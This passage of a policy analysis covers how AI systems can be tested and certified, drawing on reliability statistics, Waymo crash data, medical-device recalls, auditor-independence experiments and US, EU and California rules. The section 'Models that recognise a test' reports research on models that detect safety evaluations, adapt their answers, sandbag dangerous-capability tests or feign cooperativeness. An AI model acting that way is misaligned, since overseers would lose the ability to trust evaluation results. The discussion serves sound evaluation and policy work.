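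The delay also increases the number of systems that escape assessment. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The amendment clarifies that the exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without any assessment. Software seldom stays unchanged for long, so the exemption will often lapse, but it gives makers a reason to release products early and then put off improvements, including safety improvements. Systems meant for public authorities, such as the benefits agency's tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

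### The American rule for federal agencies

The US government regulates its own use of AI differently, by placing duties on the agency using a system rather than requiring a certificate. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects in writing. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, ensure that people can intervene, and offer those affected a way to appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system.

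If an American benefits agency bought the fraud-detection tool, it would have to test the tool on claims like its own and not rely on the vendor's declaration alone. If the vendor refused to reveal the model, the agency could still feed it test cases and study the answers. Many hospitals skipped this kind of local test with Epic's alarm, and a certificate from elsewhere cannot replace it. EU law has a partial counterpart. Before public bodies first use many high-risk systems, they must assess how those systems will affect people's fundamental rights, but the assessment need not include a new test of accuracy.

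The American rule is weak because the agency judges itself. The official who oversees an agency's AI can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency has to report waivers to OMB but doesn't need OMB's consent. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, so an agency might call its first year a pilot to avoid testing. Buyers also have less expertise than a specialised certifier would, and ten agencies that buy the same tool may each have to test it.

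Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or grant themselves a waiver. Under the memorandum's terms, any agency that had done neither had to switch the system off. Congress has directed OMB by statute to give agencies guidance on AI, but OMB writes the detailed requirements, and a new administration can rewrite them without asking Congress. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was about a year old. M-25-21 also binds only federal agencies. A Veterans Affairs hospital would have to test a sepsis alarm before relying on it, but the memorandum requires nothing of a private hospital.

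## What testing before use can establish

A certifier or buyer who tests a system has to infer from a limited number of trials how it will behave once people depend on it. Even if the system passes every trial, statistics limits what they can infer.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the vendor of the emergency triage tool says it puts a patient dangerously far down the queue less than once in 10,000 cases. A certifier runs it on n patients and finds no such error. If the true error rate is p, and one patient's result has no bearing on another's, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants the largest p that could plausibly have produced that run. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance:

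(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is p ≈ 3/n. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the certifier needs about 30,000 patients without an error.

Mount Sinai's six emergency departments see that many people in about three weeks, so the trial is feasible. The main expense is paying doctors to judge, for each patient, whether the ranking was dangerous. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the certifier needs about 47,000 patients.

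Good products can also fail a zero-error test. A tool that errs once in 30,000 cases is three times better than the standard requires, but has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a 30,000-patient trial without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000. A certifier can reject fewer good products by running a larger trial that allows a few errors, but this costs more.

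### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of the most critical aircraft systems commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this target, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test of one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average would still be 114 years.

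They also examined shortcuts, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer most versions agree on, so that a single faulty version is overruled. If two versions fail independently, each on one in 100,000 inputs, both will fail together on only one in ten billion. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could rule this out at such low failure rates. The same doubt applies to using one AI model to check another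 when both have learned from much the same data.

Faster testing helps more, at least for systems that act slowly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that takes one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing instead of more than a million if testers can run it on a new input every tenth of a second. A flight control system already takes ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest".

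Few AI systems need to meet the safety target set for aircraft. A triage tool that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 patients may well do better than a tired nurse, and a hospital can test for that error rate. Driverless cars are harder to test because injuries are common enough to measure but deaths are not.

### Injuries and deaths on the road

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to establish their reliability. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars have a lower rate would take 275 million miles without a death. They concluded that the fleets of the time would need decades or even centuries to drive such distances, and that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

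By June 2026, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The table also gives the distance a car would have to drive without any such crash to show a lower crash rate than human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Waymo's rate per million miles |
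|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | about 0.011 (national) | 275 million | Counted with serious injuries |

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries. They were in about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. They were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, against an expected 58. Since hard crashes cause both serious injuries and deaths, the cars probably prevent deaths too. But at the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so the figures for deaths alone would remain uncertain even if the cars were involved in none. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

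These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage.

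Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, so no certifier could have required it before the service opened in Phoenix in 2020. The evidence also covers many versions of the software and only certain conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities gets appreciable snow, so certifying the cars for Denver in January would require other evidence.

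### Why AI weakens the inference

The 3/n formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent and that the product stays the same. Conventional software can break these assumptions, but AI does so more often.

A test may use the wrong patients or measure the wrong thing, as with Epic's sepsis model. For a tool with one job, the certifier can address this by testing it on a sample of the patients it will serve. A general-purpose model has no fixed job. If it answers 30,000 test questions without a serious error, the resulting bound on its rate of serious errors applies to people who ask similar questions in similar proportions, and nobody knows beforehand what users will ask. For example, a nurse may ask about a child's dose of morphine when the test included no questions about drugs.

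Updates cause a different problem, because the clean trials were run on the old version. If a vendor updates the triage tool every month, a strict certifier would need trials on another 30,000 patients each month, or a convincing reason to think the change did not affect the ranking.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the Google researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. This averaged 85.8 per cent for the same five models and was 18.6 per cent for one weaker model.

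A buyer who reads "97 per cent accurate" may expect more consistency than the model has. If its errors were independent, the model would get all 16 answers in a group right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster, so the model gets most groups right every time and keeps failing on a few. Asking 3,000 questions ten times each therefore gives a certifier much less evidence than asking 30,000 different questions.

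Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results do not measure error rates in ordinary use. Human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, which is a concern when certifying systems that read camera images.

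### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, an AI model may work out that it is being tested from the wording of a question or from files that look invented. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

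A test can make a model look safer than it is, which is the more common worry, or less safe. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or present themselves as more cooperative than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite error: all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

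The cause seems to be how a model interprets the test's purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being tested, its performance did not change significantly. When they told it the test's true purpose, or a false one, its performance shifted substantially, in opposite directions. A certifier therefore cannot correct for this by lowering every result by a fixed amount.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, only the 3,000 that it mistook for real use are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The certifier does not know how many tests the model recognised. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognised a test, but the absence of such evidence does not prove that it mistook the test for real use.

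An OpenAI paper from June 2026, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, partly addresses the problem that tests differ from real use. Testers take recent real conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model respond instead of the old one. These tests are harder for the model to distinguish from real use and closer to what users actually ask. They cannot cover uses that will begin only because the new model is more capable.

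### Medical devices: approving later changes in advance

Medical, aviation and road regulators have each found ways to make decisions when testing leaves gaps. An American law from the end of 2022 lets the maker of a medical device change it without a new application if the FDA approved a plan for those changes along with the device. The EU AI Act has a similar allowance for planned changes. In the plan the FDA approves, the maker states how it will test each change and what results it will accept. For the triage tool, the plan might allow the vendor to retrain the model on each hospital's records every six months, as long as the new version misses no more critically ill patients in any age group than the old one did.

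The plan is only as reliable as the evidence for the first version, which can be limited. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure does not require the maker to test the device on new patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which led to 109 recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4 per cent) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. By the end of the study, 108 recalls remained unresolved.

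Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The estimate adjusts for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for how widely hospitals used each device, and a fault is more likely to be found in a widely used device. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, perhaps partly because their devices were more widely used.

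A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, of which 43 were recalled, half of those within about 15 months. At any given time, devices with missing information on clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as devices with published studies. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The two studies define missing evidence differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

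The timing of the recalls is therefore stronger evidence than their link with clinical testing. Many faults were discovered soon after hospitals began using the devices, and a trial of a few months might have revealed some of them. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies on new patients, or clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

### Aircraft: checking how the software was made

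Since nobody can test flight software for a billion hours, aviation authorities also look at how the developers made it. The main standard, DO-178C, grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause. At the highest grade, the developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. They must also show that the tests exercise every decision in the code, and they must have other people verify much of the work. The standard sets no failure rate for the software.

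This approach has an excellent record in airliners, but a well-run process is only indirect evidence about the product. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, notes that standards are unlikely to require measuring failure rates because this isn't practical for every system. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement was possible. The triage tool's failure rate can be measured, so a certifier should count its errors as well as examine how the vendor built it.

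The aviation method suits neural networks badly. An engineer can point to the line of code that lowers the landing gear, but no single parameter in the triage model makes it recognise sepsis. Running one patient's record through the network executes nearly all of its code, so a test that covers every line proves little.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been working on a substitute it calls learning assurance, in guidance first published in 2021 and extended in 2024. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the weather, lighting and runway types for a camera that helps pilots to land. They then show that the training data cover those conditions, keep separate data for final tests, and check that small changes in the image do not produce large changes in the output. In use, a monitor can warn the crew when conditions go outside the defined range.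 This works for a landing camera because engineers can list its conditions, but for a general-purpose model they would have to list nearly everything people might ask.

### Cars: permits in stages

California has dealt with the uncertainty by limiting how many people are exposed to it. For self-driving cars, the state has issued separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one and public use, and it can suspend any of them. A company has to build a record at one stage before moving to the next.

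The 3/n formula gives a rough measure of the harm involved in learning this way, because a product whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will, on average, fail about three times in n trials. Self-driving cars no safer than human drivers would have about three injury crashes in the 0.8 million miles needed to judge their rate of such crashes, and would cause about three deaths in the 275 million miles needed to judge their death rate. Society already accepts such losses from human drivers, so they are tolerable in a test if the cars are likely to prove safer, but three failures would be intolerable if the product were a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

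Staging also depends on a regulator that hears about failures and acts on them. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits, which took the cars off the road at once. The state said it did so partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

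### What a certifier can truthfully write

No certifier can honestly write that an AI system "is safe". A certificate for the triage tool should name the version tested and the hospitals and dates of the trial. It might report that the tool ranked 30,000 adult patients, and that doctors checked every ranking and found no dangerous errors. It might add that if the tool's rate of dangerous errors were above 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5 per cent. It should also state that the result applies only while the patients and the software stay much the same, and list what the trial left out, such as children. If the certifier also inspected the vendor's methods, it should report this separately, because an inspection does not lower the upper limit that the trial put on the error rate.

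For a general-purpose model, the certifier can report which tests it ran on which version, what the results were, and how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test. It cannot give one failure rate for all uses, so a hospital that wants to build the model into its triage system needs a separate trial of that system.

The certificate should also state how many people the error rate would affect, because a manager who sees only the word "certified" may expect no dangerous rankings. At 500,000 patients a year, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50 dangerous rankings annually.

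## Who certifies, who pays and who checks the certifier

A certificate for the triage tool is useful only if the hospital can trust whoever signs it. A state agency could test the tool itself, or license private assessors to do it, as the EU does with notified bodies. It could rely on members of a profession who can lose the right to practise, as accountants can. Or it could delegate the work to the vendor's own engineers, who would sign on the agency's behalf.

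| Who signs | Competence | Access | Independence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Often short of specialists, because companies pay more | Can demand files by law | Needs no business from the vendor, but politicians can lean on it | Usually hard to sue |
| Licensed private assessor | Can pay for specialists | Depends on the licence or contract | Weak if the vendor chooses and pays | Victims can sue if courts accept that it owed them a duty |
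| Member of a profession | Strong on procedure, often weak on AI | Depends on the law or contract | A personal licence is at stake, but the client still pays | Can be sued and struck off |
| Vendor's own staff | Know the product best | See everything | Depend on the vendor for their careers | Falls mainly on the vendor |

The agency is the hardest to hold liable, although it has the most power. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that relatives of people killed by a fire aboard a Boeing 707 could not sue the government for negligently certifying the aircraft. An American patient's family would probably face the same obstacle if a government inspector wrongly approved the triage tool.

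From 2029, a California law signed in September 2026 will require anyone who sells certain AI audits to register with the state first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Licensed accountants can avoid some of the law's rules on reporting and independence because they already answer to the state's accountancy board, which must investigate if the state finds that one of them has broken the law. An accountant can check that a vendor followed its own testing procedure, but few accountants have the medical and statistical knowledge to judge whether that procedure would reveal missed cases of sepsis.

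### The experiment in Gujarat

Most proposals for AI rely on private assessors, and most of these assessors depend for their income on the companies they assess. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of changing this arrangement. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996.

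The system had respectable safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

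The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
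- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

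About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits would have achieved less if the regulator had ignored the results.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so they could not tell how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work, because the auditor can keep the money and still invent the readings.

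A health regulator could copy this for triage tools. Vendors would pay a fixed fee into a fund, the regulator would assign the assessor, and a second team would retest one certified tool in five on fresh patient records. An assessor who falsely certified five tools would have a 67 per cent chance of having at least one retested (1 − 0.8⁵). If a retest cost as much as the original test, retesting would add a fifth to the testing bill.

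Checking assessors would be harder than in Gujarat, where pollution auditors use standard instruments. Two honest assessors may disagree about whether a patient's ranking was dangerous, so a failed retest would be weaker evidence of cheating. Random assignment would also be harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable assessors. If only two firms understand emergency medicine, vendors will soon get to know both well, even if assessors are assigned at random.

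Wealthier countries have been slow to make this kind of change. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator had testified in favour of requiring it.

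### A certified factory and uncertified gel

An assessor can also fail even when it doesn't depend on the client's money. From 1997 TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing group, was the notified body that certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP's fees can hardly have mattered to TÜV Rheinland's income.

For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and did not inspect the business records or have any implants tested. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then some 300,000 to 400,000 women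 had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the law required by assessing the design file and the quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court largely agreed, ruling that a notified body had no general obligation to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on any sign that a device might not meet the requirements. German courts then rejected one woman's claim for compensation that year, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

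The EU responded mostly by spelling out the certifiers' duties in more detail. Its law now requires notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI vendor could repeat PIP's deception more easily, by submitting one version of its triage tool for assessment and installing another. For at least some tests, the assessor should therefore take the software from a working hospital, not from the vendor.

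### Boeing employees who signed for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. It would struggle to do otherwise, because it can't employ an expert on every part of an airliner. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

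The aircraft had a new program, MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. A congressional investigation after the two crashes found that in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this session but did not tell the agency.

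The Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had the competence and access that outside assessors usually lack, but their careers depended on Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve such representatives individually and by penalising managers who interfere with them. It kept delegation, which had worked tolerably for decades.

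Self-assessment under the EU AI Act gives the maker more freedom than Boeing had. A Boeing engineer who signed on the FAA's behalf had a formal duty to the agency, and the agency could take a decision back. When the maker of hiring software assesses its own product, nobody involved represents the regulator.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing a law on bias audits in July 2023. An employer may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the software selects divided by the share it selects of the most successful group. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The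 law sets no pass mark, so it does not stop an employer from using software with a ratio of 0.3.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 373 employers without a posted audit report broke the law, used no such software or decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

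The city department that enforces the law also missed possible violations, according to an audit the New York state comptroller published in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had received two complaints in about two years, and three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line went to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, especially when the employer has failed to disclose it.

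This is better evidence about the law's design than about the auditors, since most employers apparently never published an audit that anyone could judge. An audit requirement needs someone other than the employer to decide who is covered, and an enforcer who looks for violations without waiting for a complaint.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private assessors a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would write the detailed rules, test the systems and compete for clients by offering better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did too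 much harm.

Private regulators are attractive because they can hire engineers at market salaries and change their tests in a week. But companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did, and Hadfield and Clark rely on government supervision to prevent this. Supervision could work for triage tools, since a health ministry can count dangerous rankings and compare each regulator's clients. It could not work this way for models that might help somebody make a bioweapon, because a lenient regulator's record would look perfect until the first attack. The government would have to inspect the regulator's methods, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped private regulators would supply.

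California has adopted a much weaker version. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. An early draft let private bodies certify AI systems, and a certificate might have protected the developer in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final version drops the commission and gives its work to an existing state agency.

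Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are assessors the state recognises as expert in judging AI risks. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one before developing or using an AI system. If somebody sues over harm from a system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. McNerney's office called the law the first of its kind in the country in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts it as the third, after Connecticut's and Virginia's.

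The law lets an assessor charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This forbids the most blatant arrangement in Gujarat, where a plant could agree on the report's contents before paying. But the assessor will still hope to be hired again the next year. The state can suspend an assessor for a conflict of interest or misleading reports, much as Gujarat could. But the state does not have to retest systems that an assessor has passed, so it may seldom learn that a report was misleading.

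The companion law on registration, AB 1405, forbids auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft, also in CalMatters' record of the bill, would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets members of the public report misconduct and protects auditors' employees who do so.

Other bills are introducing compulsory audits. California now requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a draft federal bill would require a licensed auditor twice a year. Under both the Illinois and federal bills, the developer still picks its auditor. Anthropic has suggested that governments explore licences for evaluators and either fund them or arrange pooled funding, so that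 no evaluator depends on one developer. Such funding would be similar to the central fund in Gujarat.

### Evaluators whom the state assigns

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, introduced a tougher bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), on 7 December 2026. It would place evaluators inside large frontier developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign the evaluators, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

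In OpenAI's trial of embedded assessments, the company chose its own evaluators. If the state assigned them, developers would lose that choice, as they did in the first of the changes in Gujarat. This would achieve less if the developer could still set the evaluators' pay, have an inconvenient one replaced or decide which employees they may talk to.

The bill would also require developers to assess catastrophic risks both before using a model internally and before releasing it, so evaluators could examine the sort of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that the public knows about such incidents largely because companies chose to report them.

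Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill if its technical faults are fixed, and lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it within a day, though their employers may not have agreed. The bill still has to pass both houses, and Newsom's successor will decide whether to sign it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft federal bill would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, so Congress could block the scheme before any evaluator started work.

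### Are there enough independent assessors?

Business groups opposing an audit bill told California's legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with neither common standards nor enough resources. People who want more audits say something similar. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) support SB 53's approach of relying on developers' own safety frameworks while the state checks their claims, but conclude that California will have to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors for the checking to work.

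The report's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. One of its authors now works for Anthropic and another for the California office that would issue emergency orders under AB 1. A third works at Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's trial, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this discredits the report. But an evaluator who may want a job at a developer in two years has a reason to soften criticism of it now, even if the developer pays no fee.

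Evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access. Even an unpaid evaluator, such as Transluce, can't study an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". If the law guaranteed that access, auditors could criticize developers with less fear of losing it. Outsiders who test public models without an invitation need a different protection, because the developer may close their accounts or sue. The California governor's expert panel recommended in 2025 that they receive legal protection similar to that of security researchers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

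The number of evaluators needed for frontier models is manageable. If six developers each needed ten full-time evaluators, the state would have to find 60 people. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluation. Some of them, though not all, would be qualified and free of ties to a developer.

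Money need not be an obstacle either. A 1 per cent levy on frontier research spending would raise at least $1 million a year from the smallest company that AB 1's strictest rules cover, and far more from the largest. For comparison, the state agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

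Among ordinary critical applications, by contrast, there may be thousands of triage tools, fraud detectors and credit scores to assess, but the work needs more common skills. Doctors and statisticians at the University of Michigan showed that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly, though they had no licence to certify AI. Many universities and hospitals have people who could do the same, and few of them hope to work for the vendor. But they lack payment for the work, a right of access to the software and a standard to test it against. The EU's shortage of notified bodies suggests that a legal deadline alone will not supply these.

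Longer bans on moving between jobs at assessors and developers would make assessors more independent, but would also make assessment work less attractive when experts are already scarce. A statistician whose next post is at a hospital might accept a two-year ban, but it could shut a frontier evaluator out of most of the well-paid jobs in the field. The public fund would have to pay evaluators enough to make up for that.

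## Government power to block a model

An independent auditor can refuse to certify a frontier model, but the developer can still release it if no law requires a certificate. A government can order the developer to stop. The European Union has had a written power to do this since August 2026. The United States has no law designed for the purpose, yet in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Proposals from Anthropic, a California legislator and a committee of British MPs would put such powers into law.

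### The European Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. However, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

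If the Commission suspects a problem, it can first demand documents. It can then evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, and require access to it, including the source code. Finally, it can tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

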